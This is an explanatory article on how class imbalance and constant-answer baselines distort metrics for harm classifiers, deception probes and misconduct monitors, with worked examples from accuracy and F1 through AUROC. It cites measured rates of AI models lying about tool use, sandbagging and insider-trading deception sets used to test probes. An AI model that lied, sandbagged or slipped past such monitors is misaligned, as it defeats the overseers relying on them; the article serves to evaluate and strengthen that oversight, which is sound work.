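# Class imbalance and majority-class baselines in harm classifiers and deception probes

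## What harm classifiers and deception probes do, and how their errors are counted

A harm classifier is a model that scores how harmful the content or intent is in text from an AI system, such as a user's prompt, the system's reply or a log of its actions. A deception probe is a small classifier that scores how deceptive a language model's output is, using the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use detectors like these to stop dangerous answers and to select conversations for human review.

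The events these detectors look for are rare, because most people who talk to a chatbot want nothing harmful and most replies contain no lie. In the usual test sets, though, harmful or deceptive cases often make up half of the examples. Class imbalance, an uneven mix of the two kinds of case, can make a good detector look bad or a poor one look good, and it can make a detector that never flags anything look nearly perfect.

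### Three ways to produce a score

HaloGuard 2.0 (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a small open model that screens chatbot replies, is a typical harm classifier. It reads the user's prompt and the reply, and at each token of the reply (a word or piece of a word) it outputs the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It needs the prompt because "Sure, here is the recipe" may be fine or alarming depending on the question. Many other harm classifiers give one verdict on the whole reply. Jailbreak detectors are harm classifiers that look for prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

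A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that grades a transcript by following written instructions, with no extra training for the task. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro this way at the UK's AI Security Institute. They defined a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The judge received the full transcript, including the other model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, the standing instructions that might have contained an order to lie. It rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a similar judge at OpenAI to grade replies in roughly 100,000 conversations for each of five models, against 19 categories of bad behaviour. Evaluators can add a category just by writing new instructions, but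 they have to run a large model for every verdict.

Probes are much cheaper, because they reuse work the language model has already done. As the model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe takes the vector at a chosen layer and holds one weight for each number in it. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

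score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries. In an example with three, an activation of (2, −1, 4), weights of (0.5, 1, 0.25) and a constant of zero give a score of (2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 1) + (4 × 0.25) + 0 = 1. The weights also form a vector, so we can picture them as a direction in the space of activations. The score then represents how far the activation lies along that direction.

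Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways to find that direction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The simpler method subtracts the average activation for honest examples from the average for deceptive ones. The other, logistic regression, fits the weights that best separate the two groups. A probe scores each token in a reply, so it has to combine many scores. A common choice is to take their mean, as Cooney and colleagues did for one of their probes.

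A probe can only learn what separates the classes in its training examples. Bajwa and Poesio presented each of 306 true facts twice, once after a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and once after a prompt describing it as deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact, so that the sentence could still end in a truth or a lie, and gave the probe activations from the cut-off fact only. If they had included activations from the system prompt, the probe could have separated the classes by the word "deceptive" alone. Traces of the instruction still remain in the activations of later tokens, so it is unclear whether such a probe detects an intention to lie or only the earlier instruction.

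Probes can screen for harm as well as deception. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks at the AI company Anthropic, in which a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. On real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000.

### From score to flag

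A detector flags the cases that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Cooney and colleagues set their judge's threshold at 8 out of 10 by rule of thumb. They ran each probe on harmless replies to ordinary instructions and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of them.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) states this second method as a general rule. The detector's user computes the score s(x) of each prompt in a set C of harmless prompts and chooses α, the share of harmless prompts they are willing to flag. The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of those scores, and the detector flags a new prompt x when s(x) > τ. With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 1%, about ten score above τ. The rule fixes the share of harmless prompts flagged in C, but that share carries over to other traffic only so far as the traffic resembles C.

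A detector that scores every token also needs a rule for turning those scores into a decision about the whole reply. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a reply as soon as one token reaches a probability of 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Lenin and colleagues chose these two conditions because a single threshold fires on isolated spikes, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot catch a harmful answer three words long.

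Flagging something is separate from deciding what to do about it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documents a system that checks AI agents' reasoning and actions. A flag from this system means that someone should review what the agent did, but it does not establish that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 conversations, 20 of them bad, and a detector that flags 18 of the bad ones and 49 of the harmless ones. A confusion table sorts the cases by what they were and what the detector did:

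| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight off it.

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad: 18 of 67, or about 27%.
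- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right: 18 + 931 out of 1,000, or 94.9%.

Recall uses only the top row of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the second. Neither changes if someone adds more harmless conversations of the same sort. Precision and accuracy combine the two rows, so they depend on how many cases of each kind the table contains.

Recall and the false-positive rate also both depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more bad cases but flags more harmless ones, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its harm classifier with a DeepSeek model. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 88.8% for the Iris classifier and 88.5% for the DeepSeek model. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the Iris classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful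 requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

A detector that never flags anything would get all 980 harmless conversations right and all 20 bad ones wrong, so its accuracy would be 98%. That is three percentage points higher than the accuracy of the detector in the table, which found 18 of the 20. Its recall and false-positive rate would both be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it flagged nothing.

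A constant classifier gives the same answer for every input. If that answer is the more common class, as here, it is the majority-class baseline. The opposite constant classifier flags everything, which gives it perfect recall but only 2% accuracy. These classifiers are useful for comparison. For example, a detector with 94.9% accuracy is less accurate than one that never flags anything, which scores 98%. Training to minimise the number of errors on data like these also pushes a weak detector towards flagging almost nothing, because almost every flag it could raise would be a mistake.

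### How rare the bad cases are, and how common they are in tests

The base rate, written π, is the share of cases in actual use that are truly harmful or deceptive, and for many kinds of harm it is far lower than the table's 2%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. Per 100,000 replies, they counted about 207 in which the model lied about its use of tools, 63 with disallowed harassment and 16 with disallowed content on violent wrongdoing. A prompted judge did the counting, so the figures include its errors. They also exclude business customers and users who had not agreed to share their data. Even if the true rate for violent wrongdoing were ten times higher than measured, a detector for it that never flagged anything would be more than 99.8% accurate.

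The test share is the share of bad cases in a test set. Whoever builds the set chooses the share, so it can be almost anything. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, used 2,332 messages and conversations to test a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. Of these, 1,179 were harmful, a test share of 51%. Cooney and colleagues built one of their lie-detection sets by pairing an honest answer with a lying one for each question, which fixes the share at half. Williams and colleagues report results on a set of prompts that had previously drawn bad behaviour from OpenAI's models. In the harassment category, 21% of GPT-5.4's replies to these prompts were unsafe, about 330 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

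Evaluators have good reasons to enrich their tests in this way, the most obvious being the cost of labelling. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of an event only if the event's rate is about 0.003% or higher. One example is not enough to estimate recall. At 16 cases per 100,000, collecting 500 cases at random would mean labelling more than three million replies. Random sampling is even less practical for rarer failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that deliberately difficult tests remain necessary because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

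Another difficulty with lies is that models "rarely spontaneously deceive", as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) write in *Telling FIBS*. To get lies for training their probes, the researchers had models play deception games, instructed or pressured them to lie, and drew on existing collections of truthful and deceptive answers. They then balanced the resulting 163,016 transcripts so that exactly half contained a lie.

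Recall is also imprecise when a test contains few bad cases. One small part of Tuzhykov's test contained 28 harmful messages, of which the service caught 19, a recall of 67.9%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 49.3% to 82.1%, so the service might be missing half of such messages or fewer than one in five. Over all 1,410 English cases, recall was 88.6%, with a narrower interval of 86.1% to 90.7%. The detector in the confusion table above caught 18 of 20 bad cases, and the method Tuzhykov used gives an interval of about 70% to 97% for its recall.

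So enrichment is sensible, and it is almost unavoidable for measuring recall. But the other measures from an enriched test can mislead readers who take them to describe real use. If the same detector, with its 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate, is tested on 500 bad and 500 harmless conversations, it flags 450 of the bad ones and 25 of the harmless ones. Its precision rises from 27% to 95%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Its accuracy falls to 92.5%, but it now beats the never-flagging classifier by a wide margin, because that classifier's accuracy has dropped to 50%.

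### The class mix and the irrelevant cue

In these examples, the proportion of bad cases produces the impressive score, regardless of how well the detector can identify them. A score can also mislead when the detector relies on a cue that correlates with the label in the data but is not the harm or the lie itself, and balancing the classes does not fix this.

Lenin and colleagues first trained HaloGuard 2.0 on 478,532 replies, of which 144,721 were unsafe. All but 2.2% of the unsafe replies were labelled unsafe from the first token, when the model had little more than the prompt to go on. It could therefore fit most of its training data by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. To test whether it had done so, they built matched pairs, each with one prompt, one safe reply and one unsafe reply. The model classified both replies correctly in 13.9% of the pairs. Labelling each reply by coin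 toss would get both right in about 25% of pairs, and a detector that used only the prompt would get both right in none, because it would give the two replies the same label.

The same version of the model had averaged an F1 of 72.8% on six public benchmarks, which did not reveal the fault. Comparing it with a constant classifier would not have revealed the fault either, because dangerous prompts draw more dangerous replies, so a detector that relies on the prompt will beat one that ignores its input. The fault appeared only in a test where the correct label could not be inferred from the prompt.

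## How a detector that ignores its input scores on accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy

If a detector gives every input the same label, its score depends only on that label, the metric and the share of positive examples in the test set. Readers can therefore calculate this score without running a detector and check whether a published result beats it. If it doesn't, the published score alone is no evidence that the detector used its input.

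### What a constant answer earns

If a fraction p of the cases in a test set are bad, a detector that flags everything has an accuracy of p, and one that flags nothing has an accuracy of 1 − p. The majority-class baseline is therefore max(p, 1 − p), which is lowest, at 50%, when the classes are equal in size.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

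where TP is the number of bad cases flagged, FP the number of harmless cases flagged and FN the number of bad cases missed. Flagging everything gives TP = pN, FP = (1 − p)N and FN = 0, so

F1 = 2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p)

A detector that never flags anything has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on bad cases and the accuracy on harmless ones. A detector that gives every input the same label gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5.

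| Test share of bad cases | Accuracy, never flagging | Accuracy, always flagging | F1, always flagging | Balanced accuracy, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 18% | 82% | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 8% | 92% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 98% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Balancing a test set lowers the accuracy baseline to its minimum, but a classifier that flags every case still gets an F1 of 0.667. A coin toss scores less. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) gives a formula for its F1 that works out to 2p / (1 + 2p), where p is the share of positive cases, or 0.5 on a balanced set. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every case the same score, expected F1 is highest when the threshold is low enough to flag them all. So a developer who tunes a useless detector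 for F1 will end up flagging everything, whereas tuning it for accuracy when bad cases are rare leads to flagging nothing.

F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive, because it leaves out correctly classified negatives. With 2% bad cases, the never-flagging classifier has an F1 of 0 if "harmful" is the positive class and 0.99 if "safe" is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to F1 partly for this reason in *Balanced Accuracy*. Macro-F1, the average of the two versions, removes the asymmetry, but its baseline still changes with the share of bad cases in the test set. A constant classifier gets a macro-F1 of 0.33 on a balanced set and can get 0.49 when 2% of cases are bad.

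### How much better than the baseline

A skill score expresses accuracy as the share of the baseline's errors that the detector removes:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Suppose a detector is 94% accurate on a test where never flagging is 92% accurate. The baseline makes 8 errors per 100 cases and the detector makes 6, so the detector's skill, the fraction of the baseline's errors it eliminates, is 2/8, or 25%. On a balanced test, where the baseline makes 50 errors per 100 cases, the same accuracy would give a skill of 88%. A classifier that always gives the more common answer has a skill of 0, and a detector that makes more errors than that has a negative skill.

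The correction matters even for test sets that look roughly balanced. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, released three sets of graded replies that researchers use to test deception probes. In one, a model plays characters who may lie. In another, it acts as a trader who may hide its use of inside information. The third covers sandbagging, which means deliberately answering questions badly.

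| Dataset | Deceptive | Honest | Majority-class accuracy | F1, always flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | 203 | 84 | 70.7% | 0.83 |
| Insider trading | 91 | 80 | 53.2% | 0.69 |
| Sandbagging | 420 | 512 | 54.9% | 0.62 |

A probe with 75% accuracy would make 47% fewer errors than the majority-class baseline on the insider-trading set, but only 15% fewer on the roleplaying set. The more common class also differs between sets. Always answering "deceptive" is the majority-class baseline on two of the sets, but it is right only 45.1% of the time on the sandbagging set.

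### A small model that flags nearly everything

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict misconduct from the steps leading up to it. It has 1,000 paired plans in five domains, including academia and cybersecurity. Each pair has an ethical and an unethical plan for the same task, and the monitor sees the unethical one only up to its first openly unethical step. In one example, a professor responds to complaints about inconsistent marking by drafting a clearer rubric, training the teaching assistants and setting up a final review of all grades. In the withheld steps, the professor uses that review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models recognised that the plan was leading to misconduct.

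The benchmark's main metric is F1. Half of the plans are unethical, so a monitor that flags every plan scores 0.667. Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, also averaged 0.667 over the five domains.

An appendix table lists each monitor's miss rate and what its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) would be if 8% of cases were bad. In academia, cybersecurity and law, Gemma3-4B missed none of the unethical plans and had a precision of 0.080. A monitor that flags everything has a precision equal to the base rate, here 0.08. Allowing for rounding, Gemma3-4B must therefore have flagged at least 99% of the ethical plans in these domains as well. In politics it missed 0.5% of the unethical plans, again with a precision of 0.080.

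The fifth domain, daily life, doesn't fit. The appendix gives it a miss rate of 62.3% and a precision of 0.067, which imply an F1 of about 0.41, but the main results give 0.664, so the two tables cannot both describe the same run. The reading of Gemma3-4B as a constant classifier is calculated from the tables in *PreAct-Bench*, not stated in the paper, and it is secure for four of the five domains.

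Gemma3-4B nevertheless outranks several much more capable systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.613 and its open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.455. The three versions of Qwen3Guard, a harm classifier from Alibaba, scored between 0.175 and 0.261. In cybersecurity, GPT-OSS-120B caught 32.5% of the unethical plans, and its precision implies that it flagged only about 0.5% of the ethical ones, so a flag was strong evidence that a plan was unethical. Its F1 there was still lower than Gemma3-4B's, at 0.489 against 0.667. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with 0.66 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.50 for Gemma3-4B.

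The same baseline casts doubt on one of the paper's comparisons. *PreAct-Bench* reports that models do worse when they reason before answering, and its examples include Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model whose F1 fell from 0.667 to 0.585. Without reasoning, this model scored exactly 0.667 in every domain, as it would if it flagged every plan. Its F1 could have fallen because it did not flag every plan when it reasoned, even if it was no worse at telling them apart. The finding looks sounder for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.588.

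The researchers did check how their monitors would fare with fewer bad cases. They used a base rate of 8%, taken from estimates of how many user queries are malicious, and acknowledged that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. To count as informative, a monitor had to miss no more than 25% of unethical plans and have a precision of at least 70% at that base rate. None of the seven monitors in the main table passed. Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning came closest, missing 26.8% with a precision of 89.2%. Gemma3-27B, which had the highest average F1 of the seven at 0.839, missed only 13.9%, but its precision was 34.9%, so about two in three of its flags would have been false alarms. Some monitors passed in single domains. In academia, for example, GPT-5.4 missed 22% and had a precision of 100%.

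### A match that is only a coincidence

A score equal to the baseline is a reason to check the confusion table, which sometimes shows that the detector does use its input. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested classifiers meant to protect a medical chatbot. They used 564 queries, of which 464 were harmful, such as a request for an Adderall dose, and 100 were harmless. Always answering "harmful" would be right 464 times out of 564, or 82.3%, and they report the same accuracy for a classifier based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

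But this classifier had a harder task than the constant one, because it had to choose among "benign" and five kinds of harm. It chose correctly for 82.3% of queries. Converted to counts, the reported percentages give 100 errors. The classifier passed 25 harmful queries as benign, flagged 45 harmless ones and put 30 harmful ones in the wrong harm category. Always answering "harmful" also makes 100 errors, one for each harmless query, so the two accuracies are the same. On the six-way task, the best constant answer is "benign", with an accuracy of 17.7%.

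If the classifiers are scored only on whether they label harmful and harmless correctly, the 30 wrong categories don't count as errors. The GPT-4.1-mini classifier then makes 70 errors, for an accuracy of 87.6% and a skill of 0.30. A second classifier, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, makes about 20 errors. Its accuracy is 96.5%, only nine percentage points higher, but its skill is 0.80. The F1 scores are even closer, at 0.93 and 0.98, because always answering "harmful" already scores 0.90.

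The 100 harmless queries that produced 45 false alarms came from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts written to look unsafe. Sheoran and Hao infer from this result that nearly half of safe patient queries would be flagged in real use, but the rate for ordinary patients' questions could be much lower, and this test cannot measure it.

In a later experiment, the GPT-4.1-mini classifier added a warning to messages it classified as harmful before the chatbot answered. By the fourth turn of a simulated attack, 26.6% of answers were unsafe, compared with 78.8% without the warnings. By then, the classifier chose the right category only 48.5% of the time. Every conversation was an attack, so a rule that put a warning on every message would have missed none of them. Comparing the classifier with such a rule would help separate the benefit of the classifier from the benefit of the warning.

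### What balanced accuracy repairs

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of guessing the more common class. It also stays the same when the class proportions in the test set change, as long as recall and the false-positive rate don't change.

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, recommend it for choosing the judge in a comparison of AI models. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in a share x of its replies. A judge will measure the share as

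y = recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x)

Youden's J is a judge's recall minus its false-positive rate, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. When a judge is used to compare two models, the difference between their measured rates equals the difference between their true rates multiplied by J. A judge with a J of 0.61 shrinks a true difference of 10 percentage points to 6.1. A judge that gives every input the same label has a J of 0, so it measures the same rate for every model.

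In one example, 83 of 1,000 replies break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of these and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Their accuracies are 84.7% and 89.5%, both below the 91.7% from never flagging, so both have negative skill. Both still carry information, since their balanced accuracies are 0.81 and 0.75, compared with 0.5 for never flagging.

The metrics disagree because they weight the two kinds of error differently. Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch, so its accuracy is lower. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the 83 violations with the accuracy on the 917 non-violations. Each catch adds 1/83 to the first and each false alarm subtracts 1/917 from the second, so one catch offsets about 11 false alarms and Judge A scores higher.

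Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of comparisons, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The size of that advantage may not carry over to real judges, because the simulation drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges flagged harmless replies more often than bad ones. The argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, which is false if the judge is lenient towards models related to it.

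### What it leaves unrepaired

A monitor that flags conversations for human review serves a different purpose from a judge that compares models. Balanced accuracy gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false-positive rate, whatever the base rate. When bad cases are rare, a point of the false-positive rate covers far more conversations than a point of recall.

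In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, 20% of the test set are violations. One judge has 25% recall and a 2.5% false-positive rate. Another has 20% recall and no false alarms among 800 harmless replies. Collot and colleagues call the first the better judge because its balanced accuracy is higher, at 0.61 against 0.60. If both judges screened 100,000 replies of which 100 were bad, the first would catch 25 and flag about 2,500 harmless replies. The second would catch 20 and might flag none, though zero errors in 800 is also compatible with a few hundred false alarms at this scale. Most review teams would choose the second. The first would still have the higher balanced accuracy, because at this base rate one more catch offsets 999 false alarms.

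Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation are two other measures that deny constant classifiers any credit. Kappa has the same form as the skill score:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the accuracy a detector would get by flagging the same number of cases at random. For a constant classifier, this equals its actual accuracy, so kappa is 0.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true labels and the detector's answers:

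MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TN is the number of harmless cases that the detector does not flag. The measure runs from −1 to 1. A constant classifier makes both the numerator and the denominator zero, so its correlation is undefined. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros in the confusion table with a tiny number, show that the correlation tends to 0 as that number shrinks, and propose setting the undefined correlation to 0.

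The Matthews correlation is most useful for detectors that are almost constant. In one of Chicco and Jurman's examples, a classifier flags 47 of 50 sick patients and 45 of 50 healthy ones, which gives an F1 of 0.66 but a Matthews correlation of 0.07. The correlation can be unstable when a detector flags very few cases, though. With one flag among 1,000 cases, 20 of them bad, it is 0.22 if the flag is right and about 0 if the flag is wrong.

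### What happens as the events grow rarer

Kappa and the Matthews correlation give constant classifiers the same value whatever the share of bad cases in the test, but a real detector's scores change with that share. The next table shows scores for the detector from the earlier confusion table, which has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, on tests with fewer and fewer bad cases.

| Measure | 50% bad | 2% bad | 0.1% bad |
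|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

As harmful cases become rarer, accuracy approaches 95%, the share of harmless cases that the detector leaves unflagged. Recall then has almost no effect on accuracy. F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation all fall towards zero because false alarms outnumber correct flags by more and more. This fall reflects a real problem for anyone acting on the flags, but it makes these metrics misleading for comparing results from different test sets. The same detector could have an F1 of 0.92 in one paper and 0.41 in another.

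Rarity also affects the threshold that maximises a metric. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) tested this with a fixed model that predicts loan defaults, removing defaulters from the test data so that their share fell from 6.64% to 0.1%. Across these tests, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from a predicted default probability of 0.16 to 0.71, and the threshold with the best Matthews correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.71. In simulations with events as rare as one in a million, the best thresholds for both metrics reached 0.99, which is close to never raising an alarm. The rarest loan test had only 42 defaulters, so its thresholds are noisy, but the direction agrees with the algebra. As false alarms come to far outnumber correct flags, a detector can keep its F1 up only by flagging less.

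Nikolopoulos treats this drift as a defect, but whether it is one depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If a miss and a false alarm each do a fixed amount of damage, the best threshold ought to rise as events become rarer, because each flag is less likely to be right. He replies that in fields such as bank supervision, the damage from a miss grows roughly in proportion to the event's rarity. This is less plausible for a harm classifier, because halving the number of dangerous requests does not make each one that gets through twice as damaging.

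In theory, the best threshold for balanced accuracy does not drift with the base rate. It is the score at which bad and harmless cases are equally dense, each measured within its own class. Nikolopoulos makes the same point, but he also reports that the best threshold moved between 0.24 and 0.60 in one set of simulations, and he counts this as instability. The score distributions never changed in those simulations and each run had only 20 to 100 bad cases, so the movement is sampling noise, not an effect of rarity on the metric.

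His own proposal adds an adjustable weight α, between 0 and 1, for how much false alarms matter:

M = recall / (α × false-positive rate + 1 − α)

This metric does not depend on the base rate, and unlike balanced accuracy it lets the user set the trade-off. But a detector that flags everything scores 1 on it for any value of α. With α at 0.1, one of the values Nikolopoulos tests, the detector in the table above scores lower, at 0.994.

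## What AUROC and average precision measure, and what they leave out

Accuracy, F1 and the other measures in the previous section depend on which cases a detector flags, so they all need a threshold. Papers on jailbreak detectors and deception probes often report AUROC or average precision instead. Both measure how well a detector's scores rank bad cases above harmless ones across all possible thresholds.

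### Counting pairs

Suppose a detector scores nine conversations, four bad and five harmless. The table lists them from the highest score down. Each row shows what happens if the detector flags that conversation and every one above it.

| Score | Conversation | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | bad | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.85 | bad | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.75 | harmless | 50% | 20% | 67% |
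| 0.60 | bad | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.50 | harmless | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.40 | harmless | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.30 | bad | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.20 | harmless | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.10 | harmless | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. It starts at zero on both axes, where the detector flags nothing. With each row down the table, the curve moves up 25 percentage points if the conversation is bad and right 20 points if it is harmless. AUROC is the area under this curve, which is 0.80 here.

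Counting pairs gives the same number. Four bad and five harmless conversations form 20 pairs of one bad and one harmless conversation. The bad conversations at 0.95 and 0.85 outscore all five harmless ones, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the one at 0.30 outscores two. The bad conversation therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, or 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

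A constant classifier gives every case the same score, so every pair is a tie. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5 whichever label it gives and whatever the mix of cases, provided the software handles ties properly. The simulations in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) ranked tied scores by their order in the data. Under that rule, a constant classifier could get an AUROC of 0 or 1 on a file that lists all the bad cases first or last. Prompted judges that grade from 0 to 10 are the most exposed to this problem because they give many cases the same grade.

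### The same value for any class mix

Now suppose the test had ten harmless conversations at each of the five harmless scores. There would be 200 pairs, the bad conversation would score higher in 160 of them, and the AUROC would still be 0.80. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They tested three classifiers of different skill on datasets with 1%, 10% and 50% positive cases, and repeated each test 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed the same across the three mixes.

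AUROC's main merit is that it allows comparisons between test sets with different shares of bad cases, without requiring an agreed threshold. The comparison still requires each class to contain similar cases across the test sets. A test set full of hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble bad ones, will give a lower AUROC than one whose harmless cases are small talk.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a particular threshold works. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the estimates would advise even the patients at highest risk against advanced surgery.

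### False-positive rates nobody would use

AUROC is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Half of that range is above 50%, where a harm classifier would be useless because it would flag more than half of all harmless conversations. False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC. If one detector caught everything in that range and another caught nothing, this would account for a difference of only 0.01 between their AUROCs.

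A standard model shows how much this matters. Assume that the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of bad cases follow a bell curve of the same width whose centre is d higher. The difference between a random bad score and a random harmless one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an AUROC of 0.95, d / √2 must be 1.645, so d is 2.33 standard deviations.

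Flagging only 1% of harmless cases requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. The harmful cases' scores are centred at that threshold, so the detector misses half of them. In general, with a threshold z standard deviations above the harmless average, recall is Φ(d − z).

| AUROC | Separation d | Recall at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
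| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Under these assumptions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses almost four in five bad cases if it may flag only one in every 1,000 harmless cases.

AUROC is an even poorer guide to recall when scores don't follow two equal bell curves, and real scores may not. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.80. In the first, which has "good early retrieval", bad cases score anywhere from 0 to 1 and harmless ones bunch near 0, so some bad cases score far above most harmless ones. In the second, which has "poor early retrieval", harmless cases score anywhere from 0 to 1 and bad ones bunch near 1, where many harmless cases also score. The score distributions they used imply that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first detector catches 32% of bad cases and the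 second catches 4%. The second catches more only when the false-positive rate exceeds about 28%.

### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, m. If A is that area, a rescaling known as the McClish correction keeps chance at 0.5 and a perfect detector at 1:

scaled partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (A − m²/2) / (m − m²/2)]

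Richardson and colleagues set m at 10% and found that the measure distinguishes between detectors like Saito and Rehmsmeier's and does not depend on the class mix. For the two detectors above, it is 0.71 and 0.57. But a 10% limit is still loose for monitoring ordinary chatbot traffic, because it includes thresholds that would flag one harmless conversation in ten.

Van Calster and colleagues object that partial AUROC is no longer the probability of ranking a pair correctly. They also see no principled way to choose the limit on the false-positive rate, because the rate doctors should tolerate depends on how common the disease is and how many cases the test catches. This second objection is weaker for a monitor with a fixed team of reviewers. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate largely determines how many harmless conversations the team has to read, so the team's capacity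 sets the limit.

A simpler remedy is to report recall at one low false-positive rate. The best-known argument for this comes from privacy research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy, even though its AUROC would be barely above 0.5.

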